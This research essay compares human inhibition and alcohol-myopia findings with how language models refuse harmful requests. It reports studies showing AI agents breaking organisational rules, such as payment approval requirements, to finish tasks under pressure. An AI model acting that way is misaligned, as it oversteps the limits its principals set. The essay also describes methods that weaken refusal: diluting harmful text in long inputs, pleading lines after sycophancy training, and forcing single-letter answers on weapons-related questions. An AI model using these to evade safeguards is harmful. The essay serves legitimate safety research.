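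Removing the refusal direction doesn't settle this either. Without refusal, complying would beat a lower-scoring deflection whether complying scored 3 or 8. To find a suppressed answer, researchers would have to look inside the model for a tendency to comply that starts out strong and then weakens.

### Is compliance the stronger response?

To say which response is prepotent in a chat model, we need a more exact definition of "prepotent". In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023), the prepotent response is whatever an agent's default policy would do, and control is a departure from that default. The paper's simulated agent has two networks. One learns a simple default policy, which gives a probability for each possible action. The other chooses the agent's actions and is penalised more the further it departs from the default. After training on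 the Stroop task, the default network read the word whatever the instruction was, and the other network departed from it most when it had to name a conflicting colour.

A chat model's closest equivalent to a default is the base model that developers trained it from. But the simulated agent runs its default network at every step, while a chat model doesn't contain a separate copy of its base model, so it can behave very differently from the base model without overriding anything when it replies. Still, if base models readily complied with harmful requests, that would be some evidence that compliance is the default and refusal has to overcome it.

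*Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) tested three base models on 100 harmful instructions, counting a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the instructions on average, compared with 90% for the chat models built from them. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not just refusing at random.

In two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, chat training seemed to strengthen a mechanism the base models already had. In each base model, adding the chat model's refusal direction caused more refusals, and removing it almost eliminated them.

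These base models may have learned to refuse from other chatbots. Their makers trained both after ChatGPT's replies had spread across the web. Readers of the post also pointed out that developers now shape pretraining data more than the name "base model" suggests. Google filtered unsafe text out of the data for Gemma 2. The developers of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, added instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models.

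The third model, Meta's LLaMA 1, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. But its refusals were short and blunt, and when the researchers steered it towards refusing, it often replied that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Removing the refusal direction did not stop it from refusing. Pythia, another base model, refused 13% of the requests and often wrote nonsense. With a prompt that introduced a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals also gave inability as the reason.

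That prompt may have its effect because a base model continues the document it is given. In a document about a polite assistant, that character would probably turn down a request for help with a crime, while a henchman in a crime story probably would not. A base model therefore has no single default response to a harmful request, because the most likely reply depends on who seems to be speaking.

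The 52% of instructions that the base models did not refuse are also weak evidence of a tendency to comply. Some replies just repeated the instruction or made little sense, and others may have been refusals in unusual words. But An, Kim and Kim (2024) argue in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* that pretraining already gives models the ability to understand and answer instructions. Models therefore seem able to both refuse and comply before developers train them to be assistants.

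Later training could make either response the stronger one. Cohen and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment by MacLeod and Dunbar in which people learned to use colour words as names for unfamiliar shapes. Colour naming is the weaker habit in the Stroop task, but here it was stronger at first. The colour of a shape interfered with naming the shape, but the shape's name did not interfere with naming its colour. After 20 days of practice, the pattern had reversed.

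Developers train chat models to be helpful but to refuse certain kinds of request. With enough training, refusing could become the prepotent response to anything that looks harmful, even if helping remains the habit everywhere else. This would reverse the comparison with a person resisting sweets, because a model that gave in to a persuasive user would be acting against its strongest habit.

### What refusal training changes

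Refusal training might lower the score of compliant replies, raise the score of refusals, or do both. When a model learns by imitating examples, the standard training rule pushes in both directions. At each token, the target is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token. The rule pushes each token's score up or down in proportion to the difference between its target and its current probability:

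change in score ∝ target − probability

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to a word that opens a refusal, 0.7 to a word that opens a helpful answer, and 0.2 to all other words combined. Training on a refusal raises the refusing word's score in proportion to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. It lowers the helpful word's score in proportion to 0.7, and the other words' scores in proportion to a total of 0.2. Training therefore pushes compliance down harder when the model was more likely to comply. In practice the changes are less neat, because training can only change the scores by changing weights that many other predictions depend on.

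Lowering the score of a helpful opening looks like suppression, but it happens during training. When a user later sends a harmful request, that opening may already have a low score, with no process lowering it at that point. The model would then be like someone who has lost their taste for sweets and has no urge to resist. Refusal is inhibition only if a tendency to comply survives training and arises again when the request arrives.

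The base-model results for Qwen and Gemma suggest that training amplified an existing tendency to refuse. But the post counted refusals without measuring the scores of compliant openings, so it doesn't show how much training also lowered those scores.

A refusal also has to compete with the helpful reply, because a model always has to output something. Even an empty reply requires an end-of-turn token. Suppression is still possible, since the model could weaken the helpful reply while selecting the refusal. But competition is the more natural starting assumption, because possible replies compete to some extent whenever a model writes anything.

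### Models on tests of inhibition

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models and compared the results with published human data. In the Stroop task, the models had to report a colour label and ignore a word. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% when the two matched to 55.5% when they conflicted, while people's fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. When the two conflicted, the models gave the word instead of the colour label 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people.

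Larger models did much better. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict raised the error rate only about four percentage points more than in people, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the go/no-go task, the models had to answer PRESS for one colour and WITHHOLD for any other. They pressed wrongly on 25.4% of no-go trials, close to the 21.4% for people, but the nine largest models never did. Their result may show only that they can follow a simple rule, though it would be remarkable for a person responding under time pressure. The text version has no deadline, and WITHHOLD is a word the model has to write, so the model never has to stop itself from responding.

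The text version of the Stroop task also loses the contrast between reading and colour naming. A written label replaces the ink, so the model has to choose between two words, and it may have no stronger tendency to read one than the other. Some of its errors could come from mixing up which word to report.

Human studies of these tasks also depend heavily on response times, because people usually answer correctly but take longer. An untimed text task can't measure this delay, or the ability to cancel a movement that has already begun. The probability a model assigns to the correct answer can partially substitute for response time. De Langis and colleagues found in their flanker experiment that conflicting letters lowered this probability even when the model answered correctly.

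The two flanker tests gave different results. De Langis and colleagues used letters and found that models answered only about half of the conflicting items correctly. Hou and colleagues used arrows and found that conflict raised models' error rate by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 5.9 in people, a difference that could be due to chance. Arrows may be easier because they point to the answer, whereas letters require the model to apply a rule about which response each one stands for. But the average for arrows also includes models that did no better than guessing, and conflict can hardly raise the error rate of a model that is already guessing. Among the 18 models that beat chance on matching arrows, conflict raised the error rate by about 32 points more than it did in people.

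These tasks also don't seem to measure a single ability in models. Hou and colleagues grouped Stroop, flanker and go/no-go together as tests of cognitive control, and sorted the other tasks into four more groups. Scores on tasks in the same group were no more closely related than scores on tasks in different groups. About 15% of random groupings predicted the scores of unfamiliar models at least as well as theirs did. With only 13 tasks, the study can't rule out a general capacity for inhibition, but a model's Stroop score is not a good measure of one.

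*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to separating suppression from competition. Wang gave familiar words temporary meanings. One prompt defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor". The correct answer was "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" favored "hospital". A control prompt redefined a neutral word such as "class" in the same way. This kept the two possible answers the same and provided the kind of neutral baseline MacLeod considers essential.

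With the control prompts, one small Gemma model gave "forest" about 17 million times the probability of "hospital". When the redefined word was "doctor", the ratio fell to about 3,000. The correct answer was far more probable in both cases, so a test that scored only the model's answer would have missed the interference. All 11 models Wang tested showed interference on average. For three of the four kinds of redefinition, all except redefining a word as its opposite, interference was greater when the familiar association was stronger.

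Wang then used these opposites to study activations inside five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Copying activations from the control prompt into the conflicting one, at the redefined word, its new meaning and the later question, restored nearly all of the correct answer's lost lead over the tempting one. The lead did not recover if the activation for the new meaning came from a different item. The tempting answer's score fell in both cases, and fell further when the lead did not recover. Whether the lead recovered therefore depended on the correct answer's score. In four of the five models, that score barely changed or fell by less than 2 when the lead recovered. When the lead did not recover, the correct answer's score fell by at least 7.7 in every model.

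Weakening a habitual answer, then, is not enough if the intended answer loses its support. This fits the Stroop model of Cohen and colleagues, in which the goal supports the weaker response. But the activation from another item usually represented a different new meaning, so the correct answer may have lost support simply because the model received the wrong word. Language models can also suppress wrong answers. Wang cites earlier research that found components that lower the scores of wrong tokens without raising the score of the right one.

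None of these three studies tested refusal, so they can't show whether a model that resists a misleading word also resists a persuasive user. But researchers could use Wang's approach to study refusal by tracking the scores for complying and refusing separately at each layer, on a harmful request and a harmless near-copy of it. If the model holds back an answer, its tendency to comply should start about equally strong for both requests, then fall for the harmful one as later layers register the harm. If that tendency is weak for the harmful request from the start, the model had no stronger response to hold back.

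## What did the myopia experiments find in people?

The inhibition hypothesis also holds that a prominent reason to comply can defeat a refusal even while the model still detects the harm. Much of the evidence on how immediate cues defeat restraint in people comes from experiments with alcohol. Psychologists have two main explanations for why people who have been drinking often do things they know are unwise. One is disinhibition, in which alcohol weakens restraint whatever the circumstances. The other is myopia, in which alcohol narrows attention, so that behaviour depends on the most salient cues.

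### Narrowed attention and conflicting cues

In their 1990 alcohol myopia theory, the psychologists Claude Steele and Robert Josephs proposed that alcohol reduces how much information a person can process at once. A drunk person still notices salient cues, because doing so takes little effort, but often misses distal constraints, which are rules or consequences remote from the act itself. For example, someone deciding whether to drive home from a bar can see their car keys and feel tired, but has to imagine a possible accident.

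If this is right, alcohol should change behaviour most when strong cues to act compete with strong cues to refrain, a situation psychologists call inhibition conflict. A simple formula with invented numbers shows why:

tendency to act = (a × pull) − (b × restraint)

Here a and b are the shares of attention that the pull and the restraint receive. For a sober person, both are 1. Suppose the pull is more salient and alcohol cuts attention to the restraint to 0.3. With a pull of 6 and a restraint of 5, alcohol raises the tendency from 6 − 5 = 1 to 6 − 0.3 × 5 = 4.5. If the restraint is 1 instead, alcohol raises the tendency only from 5 to 5.7.

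Steele and Southwick (1985), in *Alcohol and social behavior I*, had already found this pattern across 34 studies of alcohol's effect on 12 kinds of social behaviour. They rated each test as high or low in conflict and checked their ratings against those of independent judges. Intoxicated people behaved more extremely than sober people by only a tenth of a standard deviation in low-conflict tests, but by a full standard deviation in high-conflict tests. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average drinker was more extreme than about 54% of sober people when conflict was low and 84% when it was high. The effect of conflict grew with the dose of alcohol, and people's expectations about alcohol did not explain it.

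This is a large difference, but disinhibition could also produce it, because weakening someone's restraint changes little if they had nothing to restrain. Steele and Southwick themselves attributed the result to damaged inhibitory processing, including the ability to foresee bad consequences and recall one's standards. The studies they compared also differed in many ways besides conflict, so a better test would manipulate the cues directly.

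### The reversal prediction

The two explanations predict different behavior when the cue to refrain is more salient. In the formula, alcohol then reduces attention to the pull, so the drinker's tendency to act is 0.3 × 6 − 5 = −3.2, compared with 1 for the sober person. If alcohol always weakened restraint, the drinker's tendency would still be 4.5.

| Most salient cue | Disinhibition predicts | Myopia predicts |
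|---|---|---|
| A reason to act | Drinkers show less restraint than sober people | Drinkers show less restraint than sober people |
| A reason to refrain | Drinkers show less restraint than sober people | Drinkers show more restraint than sober people |

Only the bottom row can distinguish myopia from disinhibition. Some later descriptions of the myopia theory blur the distinction. *Why Some but Not Others?*, which concerns alcohol and sexual risk, describes attention as narrowing towards cues to act and away from cues to refrain. That version explains why conflict matters but no longer predicts a reversal, so in practice it is hard to distinguish from disinhibition.

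### Drink-driving and condom use

Tara MacDonald's research group first studied drink-driving, in one laboratory experiment and two field studies. When asked about drink-driving in general, intoxicated and sober people were equally opposed to it. When the question included an excuse, such as having only a short way to drive, intoxicated people were less opposed than sober ones. This gives the myopia account some support, since simple disinhibition should have affected the answers to both questions. But the researchers had only made a reason to drive more salient, not a reason to refrain.

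MacDonald, Fong and colleagues (2000), in *Alcohol myopia and condom use*, tested both rows of the table across four studies. With cues that encouraged sex, intoxicated people reported stronger intentions to have unprotected sex than sober people did. With subtle cues to be careful, the two groups reported equally cautious intentions in the first three studies. In the fourth, which used strong cues, intoxicated people were more cautious than sober people. Disinhibition does not easily explain any of the four results, but only the last is the reversal that myopia predicts.

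The best-known version of this research used hand stamps. According to Salon's *Safety in a glass?* (2000), the researchers studied 800 people in five bars in Calgary. In one study, patrons had their hands stamped with a smiley face or a message such as "Safe Sex" or "AIDS Kills". They took a breath test, read about a sexual encounter and answered questions about what they would do. MacDonald told reporters that, compared with sober people, intoxicated people were half as likely to report that they intended to have sex without a condom if they had the "AIDS Kills" stamp, and more likely if they had the smiley face.

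It's unclear whether that reversal happened in the bars. Shuper (2019), in *Following a Contextual Approach to HIV Prevention and Designing Alcohol Challenge Studies*, labels MacDonald's third study a field experiment and the fourth a laboratory experiment, and MacDonald and colleagues report greater caution only in the fourth. So intoxicated people in the bars may have been only as cautious as sober ones. Salon also suggests that drunk couples may take more precautions than sober ones, but the researchers measured intentions about an imagined encounter, not what the patrons did later.

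### Distracting people from a provocation

Giancola and Corman (2007) measured aggression with a reaction-time game in which participants exchanged mild electric shocks with a fictitious opponent. Receiving shocks was the salient provocation, and intoxicated players retaliated more strongly than players who had drunk a placebo. When players also had to do a memory task, the intoxicated group was less aggressive than the placebo group. In a second experiment, remembering four items in order reduced aggression, but easier and harder versions of the task did not.

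*Alcohol myopia and goal commitment* describes a similar result for anxiety. People who expected to give a speech became more anxious after drinking if the speech was salient, and less anxious if they were busy rating art slides.

These results show that drinkers respond strongly to whatever occupies their attention. They are less direct evidence about restraint, because the memory task gave players no reason to refrain from hurting someone and may only have kept them from thinking about the provocation. *Alcohol, violence, and the Alcohol Myopia Model* used the same kind of game to explore ways of preventing violence, but with only 16 men, all intoxicated. Without a sober group, it could not test whether alcohol made the cues more powerful.

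### Making bad odds hard to ignore

Wagner, Sevincer and colleagues (2018), in *Alcohol Intake Can Reduce Gambling Behavior*, tested the reversal prediction more carefully. In the first of their four studies, students drank either vodka and tonic or tonic alone, and the researchers told everyone that they were getting alcohol. The students then received €5 to play a computerised slot machine at 10 cents a spin, and could stop at any time and keep what was left. For half of them, the machine showed the 1-in-100 chance of winning the jackpot in large letters and the €100 prize in small ones. For the rest, the sizes were reversed. The software gave every student the same preset sequence of wins and losses.

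The second study repeated this with longer odds, a bigger prize, and people who had gambled in the previous three months. In the third, people chose between pairs of lottery tickets, one offering a larger prize at longer odds. For example, they might choose between a 1% chance of €40 and a 20% chance of €2, both worth 40 cents on average. The table gives the mean number of spins played in the first two studies and the mean number of riskier tickets chosen in the third.

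| Study | Alcohol, odds in large print | Placebo, odds in large print | Alcohol, odds in small print | Placebo, odds in small print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: spins | 26.2 | 43.5 | 37.5 | 43.5 |
| Recent gamblers: spins | 29.2 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| General public: risky tickets out of 25 | 9.1 | 13.9 | 12.6 | 15.7 |

In all three studies, drinkers who saw the odds in large print gambled least. Print size made no difference to sober students, who played 43.5 spins either way. In the slot-machine studies, drinkers and sober people rated their chances as equally low whichever machine they saw, so the large print seems to have changed how much the odds influenced drinkers, not what they believed about them. This is close to what the inhibition hypothesis requires of a model that recognises harm and complies anyway, although here the neglected fact was a reason to stop, and it affected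 behaviour once it was prominent.

The lottery result is weak evidence for myopia. Drinkers chose 4.8 fewer risky tickets than sober people when the odds were in large print, and 3.1 fewer when the odds were in small print. Myopia predicts a bigger difference with large print, but with about 28 people in each group, the gap of 1.7 tickets could easily be chance. Most of the effect may have been a general tendency for drinkers to play safe. The study with recent gamblers is the clearest of the three, because drinkers there played less than sober people with large print and slightly more with small print.

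Eye-tracking in the lottery study partly supported the proposed mechanism. When the odds were in large print, drinkers looked at the odds for 36 milliseconds longer than at the prizes, while sober people looked at the prizes for 36 milliseconds longer. This shift in attention statistically accounted for about 1.3 fewer risky choices, which was less than half of the total difference, and the uncertainty range for that estimate extended almost to zero.

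In the fourth study, Wagner and colleagues took their slot machine to a bar and tested 121 patrons. When the machine showed the odds in large print, patrons who had drunk more played fewer spins, but there was no such relationship with small print. Patrons with a blood alcohol level of 0.10% played about 20 fewer spins with large print than with small print. The patrons chose how much to drink, so heavier drinkers may have differed from lighter ones in other ways, but those differences could not easily explain why the relationship depended on the size of the print.

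None of these studies tested the top row of the table. In a pilot, people rated the prize in large print as no more salient than the odds in small print, perhaps because they expect a slot machine to advertise its prize. The researchers therefore did not predict that drinkers would gamble more when the prize was in large print.

An earlier pair of experiments used a different kind of restraint, the knowledge that a goal is probably out of reach. Sevincer, Oettingen and Lerner (2012), in *Alcohol Affects Goal Commitment by Explicitly and Implicitly Induced Myopia*, recruited 108 students for each. Every student named an important goal they thought they were unlikely to achieve, such as becoming a professional footballer. When the questionnaire reminded students in bold type that success was unlikely, drinkers rated their commitment at 3.2 on a 7-point scale, against 4.0 for the placebo group,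 a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Without the reminder, drinkers were slightly more committed than the placebo group, at 4.2 against 3.8.

The second experiment replaced the reminder with words such as "unattainable", which flashed on a screen too briefly for students to notice. The difference was larger, at 3.6 against 4.6. But attempts to replicate subliminal priming have had mixed results, so this result needs independent confirmation more than the others do.

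### Narrowing attention without alcohol

Alcohol does more than narrow attention, so Traci Mann and Andrew Ward instead narrowed people's attention by giving them a demanding mental task. They called the result attentional myopia. In their experiments, published in 2000, dieters ate more during a demanding task than during an easy one. This finding alone could mean that dieting takes effort and that the demanding task used up the effort available.

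In 2004 they tested whether the effect would reverse. A heavy mental load again led dieters to eat more when food was the salient cue, but the same kind of load led them to eat less when reminders of their diet were salient. If load simply disabled self-control, it should not have helped dieters eat less, even with the reminders. With Erika Westling, they later reported a similar pattern in smokers, who smoked less under heavy load when the salient cues discouraged smoking.

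These experiments are useful because participants couldn't have been acting on beliefs about how drunk people behave, and because the researchers measured eating and smoking directly. They also offer a closer comparison for a language model than the alcohol experiments do, since a model can have too much to process but can't be drunk. Unlike ego depletion, mental load affects people while they are still doing the other task.

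### How reliable are the findings?

The reversal has appeared in several kinds of behaviour, but usually in small studies. The laboratory gambling experiments had roughly 30 people in each group, and chance can produce large differences between groups that small. The gambling and goal experiments also came from overlapping teams at the University of Hamburg. No large preregistered replication of the condom, gambling or dieting reversals appears to have been published. Researchers who preregister a study commit to their sample and analysis in advance, which prevents them from choosing the comparison that looks best afterwards.

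Larger bodies of evidence mostly concern the less informative half of the prediction. Shuper lists meta-analyses of alcohol and sexual decisions as support for myopia, but disinhibition explains an average increase in risky intentions just as well. Shuper also notes that laboratory studies rarely aim for a blood alcohol level above 0.08% and do not go beyond 0.10%, so a reminder that works on mildly drunk participants may not work on people drunk enough to have trouble reading it.

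Expectations may also have affected the results, because people who think they are drunk may behave as they believe drunk people do. The placebo groups controlled for this only partly. In the first gambling study, the placebo group guessed that they had drunk the equivalent of 2.2 bottles of beer, while the alcohol group guessed 3.4. But Wagner and colleagues point out that most people expect alcohol to increase gambling, so expectations are unlikely to explain why drinkers stopped sooner.

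Some experiments have found no effect of alcohol, or an effect that myopia did not predict. Balodis, MacDonald and Olmstead (2006) found that intoxicated and sober people did equally well on a card game that rewards avoiding risky decks, although their instructions did affect their choices. *A Participant Walks Into a Bar…* tested people's reactions to being left out of a ball-tossing game on a tablet. People who felt more drunk were less distressed, whereas myopia predicts that alcohol should intensify the distress. Their measured blood alcohol made no difference. *The Effect of Alcohol and Sexual Arousal on Explicit and Implicit Condom* found that alcohol lowered intentions to use a condom, but no more so when people were aroused. Alcohol also weakened the link between those intentions and people's stated attitudes to condoms, which fits the idea that drinkers neglect their more remote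 reasons. The study was small, so its failure to detect an effect of arousal is weak evidence that none exists.

Experiments have given mixed support to the claim that alcohol narrows attention. Fleming, Bartholow and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Alcohol on Sequential Information Processing*, note that experiments designed to isolate visual attention have often failed to find narrowing. In one, alcohol didn't reduce the number of objects people could hold in mind, but impaired their memory for sequences.

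Fleming and colleagues therefore looked for narrowing in time. They gave 71 people a placebo, a low dose or a high dose of alcohol, then asked them to classify a series of tones as high or low. Drinkers responded more slowly when a tone differed from the one just before it, while the placebo group did not. This suggests that alcohol gives extra weight to the most recent event. But the slowing was about 16 milliseconds at the low dose and 5 at the high dose, whereas a simple version of the theory would predict more narrowing with more alcohol.

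### Does alcohol impair control itself?

The rival view is that alcohol damages executive functions, the abilities people use to direct their thoughts and actions, including inhibitory control. Fleming and colleagues point out that many experiments cited for myopia require people to switch between tasks. Drinkers might do badly in these experiments because alcohol makes them worse at switching, even if they can take in as much information as when sober.

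Alcohol may also make decisions less consistent. McMullin, McCarthy and Davis-Stober (2021), in *A model of decision making under alcohol intoxication*, propose a mathematical model with separate parameters for this effect and for myopia. The first makes a drinker's impression of each option noisier, and the second changes how much attention the drinker gives each feature of the options. Noise pushes choices towards chance, so a person who turns down a risky offer nine times out of ten when sober might do so only seven times out of ten with more noise. This looks like a loss of restraint, but noise alone would not make a cautious person more cautious.

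However, impaired control could produce a reversal if the salient cue changes which response is prepotent. Sober people may need little control to keep gambling at a machine that advertises its prize. When the machine prominently displays terrible odds, the immediate response may be to stop, and continuing may take effort. Someone with impaired control would then be more likely to stop than a sober person. The same reasoning applies to a dieter looking at reminders of their diet. So the reversal is good evidence against the idea that alcohol or mental load simply releases whatever people were holding back, but it doesn't show that control is intact.

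It also doesn't show that restraint works by suppression. A reason to refrain could instead support a competing response, as in the Stroop model of Cohen and colleagues. If myopia is the right explanation, some human lapses that look like failures of inhibitory control happen because the reason for restraint had too little influence on the decision, even though the person was able to hold back.

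## Do immediate cues crowd out a model's safety constraints?

Alcohol and demanding tasks can narrow people's attention. The nearest equivalent for a language model is extra text, which can take attention away from a safety rule or from the harmful part of a request.

### How extra text dilutes attention

Each layer of a model contains many attention heads. When the model processes a token, each head gives that token and every earlier one a relevance score, s. It then converts the scores into weights:

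wᵢ = e^sᵢ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ)

The weights always add up to 1, so a head can give one token more weight only by giving others less. Suppose a safety rule takes up 20 tokens of a 100-token text. If every token has the same score, the rule gets 20% of the weight. In a 2,000-token text, it gets 1%. *Harness as an Asset* (2026), which proposes limiting each AI agent to the text its own task needs, attributes models' gradual neglect of strict safety requirements in long engineering documents to this effect.

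But heads score some tokens higher than others. If each token of the rule scores 8 points higher than the tokens outside it, the rule still gets about 97% of the weight in the 2,000-token text. How much dilution reduces a rule's weight therefore depends on how much higher the heads score its tokens than the rest.

A model processes every token at every layer however long the text is, whereas a drunk person, according to alcohol myopia theory, takes in less information overall. The rule stays in the model's context word for word. As the text gets longer, only the rule's share of the attention weight shrinks, and it may shrink in some heads and not in others.

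Attention weight is also an imperfect measure of influence. A head multiplies each token's weight by the information that token supplies, v, and adds up the results:

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Suppose the rule has an attention weight of 0.02 and a value of 50, while the rest of the text has a weight of 0.98 and a value of 0.1. The rule contributes 1 to the output, about ten times as much as the rest of the text. Later layers may amplify that contribution or leave it unused.

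In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured dilution in guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe so that another system can block it. They placed short harmful texts among harmless Wikipedia passages, in inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. The average detection rate of 13 guards fell from 76.0% on the shortest inputs to 25.1% on the longest. When they filled the same space with copies of the harmful text, detection fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%, so most of the loss came from the harmless text rather than from length. The guards differed greatly, with one falling from 86% to almost zero and another only from 84% to 69%.

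In the six guards that Chen and colleagues examined internally, attention to the harmful text fell three- to fivefold as inputs became 128 times longer. That drop is small relative to the added length, which suggests that the guards were still picking out the harmful text quite well. The researchers then boosted attention to the harmful text in the 5% of heads best at finding it. An eightfold boost raised detection by 6.4 percentage points, while boosting random heads had no effect. Deleting all the surrounding text raised detection by 22.5 points. Lost attention therefore caused some of the failures. The boost may have helped less than deletion because it missed other heads that matter, or because the harmless text also affected the guards in other ways.

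A guard model only has to recognise harm, and has no request to fulfil. If long contexts affect chat models the same way, those models fail to refuse because they no longer detect the harm. That would count against the inhibition hypothesis, which requires a model to detect the harm and comply anyway. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that long stretches of harmless reasoning weaken the refusal signal in chat models. The model could be detecting less harm, or responding less to the harm it detects.

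### Urging a model to comply

A simple way to test an immediate cue is to add it to a request and change nothing else. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) did this with 296 harmful requests in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal*. They gave models each request on its own and, in a separate conversation, with a line urging the model to answer. They used four lines, based on praise, trust, dependence and disappointment, and always paired each request with the same one.

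The team tested three Qwen3.5 base models before and after training them on a mixture of ordinary replies and sycophantic ones, which flatter users or endorse whatever they say. The team also trained versions with a sycophancy feature added to the activations. Because the feature already supplied some sycophancy, these models had less to learn, and they were less sycophantic once the team removed the feature. The table gives the refusal rates.

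| Model | Version | Request alone | Request with urging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Base | 41.9% | 65.2% |
| | Sycophancy training | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| | Sycophancy training with added feature | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| 9 billion parameters | Base | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| | Sycophancy training | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| | Sycophancy training with added feature | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 35 billion parameters | Base | 88.9% | 91.9% |
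| | Sycophancy training | 80.4% | 64.2% |
| | Sycophancy training with added feature | 85.8% | 90.5% |

Urging the model not to refuse made refusal more common in all three base models. Perhaps people with harmless requests rarely plead this way, so the plea works as a warning. After ordinary sycophancy training, the same lines lowered refusal by 13 points in the 9-billion-parameter model and 16 points in the largest one, though they still raised it in the smallest. So researchers can't tell from a cue's wording whether it will raise or lower refusal.

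Nothing in this experiment narrowed the models' attention. A simpler explanation for the reversal in the larger models is that training taught them to please users who plead, which strengthened their tendency to comply. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the models still recognised the harm when they complied. They present it as an untested hypothesis that a model recognises the harm but complies to please the user.

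Reducing sycophancy did not reliably increase refusal. In the largest model, adding the feature at one strength cut sycophantic replies from 345 to 131 out of 400 on a separate test, but refusals of plain harmful requests rose only from 237 to 242 out of 296. In the smallest model, the refusal rate for plain harmful requests was 7 points lower in one version than after ordinary sycophancy training, and 34 points higher in another version trained with a stronger feature. Adding random features sometimes improved refusal just as much.

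The benefit was more consistent when the user urged the model to comply. In all three models, the versions in the table with the added feature refused such requests more often than the versions with ordinary sycophancy training. This would make sense if eagerness to please matters mainly when the user makes clear what would please them. However, the researchers describe some of these training settings as exploratory, and the feature strength that worked best varied widely between models.

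### Asking for a single letter

An instruction about answer format can suppress refusal without giving the model any reason to comply. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested two small models on 3,668 multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, asking each question once with the answer options and once as an open question. When a model refused the open version, it almost never refused the multiple-choice version, and it answered correctly about as often as it did on questions it had never refused.

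The instruction to answer with only a letter mattered more than the options themselves. The researchers looked at questions that the Llama model usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. When they showed the options without demanding a letter, the probability that the reply would begin with the model's usual first word of refusal was about 0.5. When they told the model to answer with only a letter, it fell to about 0.05. It made no difference whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message, so the effect did not depend on the instruction being the most recent text.

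The researchers used a tuned lens, which estimates from each layer's activations which token the model will produce, to see when each response formed. For open questions, the probability of refusal rose gradually between about layers 11 and 25 in Llama and layers 16 and 35 in Qwen. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped at layers 15 to 18 in Llama and 22 to 25 in Qwen, while the probability of refusal stayed near zero throughout.

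The researchers conclude that the quick choice of a letter pre-empts the slower build-up of refusal. To test this, they disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that most strongly promoted the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. In Qwen, however, refusal did not return.

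The rise in Llama does not show that the letter had been suppressing refusal. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making the letters less likely makes other openings more likely even if the responses only compete.

The timing also counts against the idea of a race. At layer 11 in Llama, before the letter's probability jumped, activations for the multiple-choice questions already pointed much less towards refusal. Their cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.04, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 for the same questions in open form and 0.03 for harmless ones. The lens may detect a choice only after it starts to form, but the letter's early lead is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The format may instead have made the model treat the text as an exam question rather than a request for help. Choosing a letter also reveals less than writing an explanation,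 so the model may have represented it as less harmful. The study could have tested this by measuring the harmfulness direction, but it did not.

### Moving the rule closer

If distal constraints fail because they are remote, stating a rule more prominently should help. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In each of its 97 office scenarios, an agent could not finish its task without breaking a rule, such as one requiring two signatures before a payment. In one version, the rule appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to, and in another, the user stated it in the instructions.

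The researchers also varied the pressure to finish. In half of these runs, they told the agent to keep going until the task was complete, and an automatic message sent it back to work whenever it stopped early. The table shows how often 12 models broke the rule, on average.

| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

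Moving the rule from a document into the instructions had a large effect. All 12 models broke it less often, and without pressure one Gemma model's violation rate fell from 66.0% to 1.5%. But the models varied widely. Without pressure, six broke document rules in at least half of the runs, and the other six did so in about 6% or fewer.

The agents had seen the rules they broke, although this looks like crowding out. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting, so the rule was recent text when the agent broke it. Under pressure, the most common reason agents gave for overriding a rule was the user's goal.

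People with myopia can neglect facts they still remember. Drinkers at the slot machine rated their chances as low whichever machine they saw, but the odds influenced them more when the print was large. Something similar may have happened to these agents. But the user's instructions differ from a document in authority as well as prominence, and Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to a preference for rules that come from the user. The instructions also specified which items the rule covered, whereas an agent given the document had to work that out by combining the rule with the tool outputs.

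Pressure also did not clearly do more damage to the remote rule. It raised violations by 11.4 percentage points for document rules and 3.8 for rules in the user's instructions, which seems to favour crowding out, but it multiplied the odds of a violation by 1.6 for document rules and 1.9 for the user's. The experiment does not test the reversal, because pressure added a reason to finish without necessarily narrowing attention. It also concerns work rules, which models may treat differently from requests they are trained to refuse.

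Other experiments suggest that the content of the text around a rule matters more than its length. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), 12 models investigated a simulated software fault after reading a file of eight formatting rules. Adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools to the context increased the rate of breaking at least one rule by 12.7 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 points in Llama 3.3. Similar but slightly longer descriptions with neutral content reproduced 38% of the effect in Gemini and none of it in Llama.

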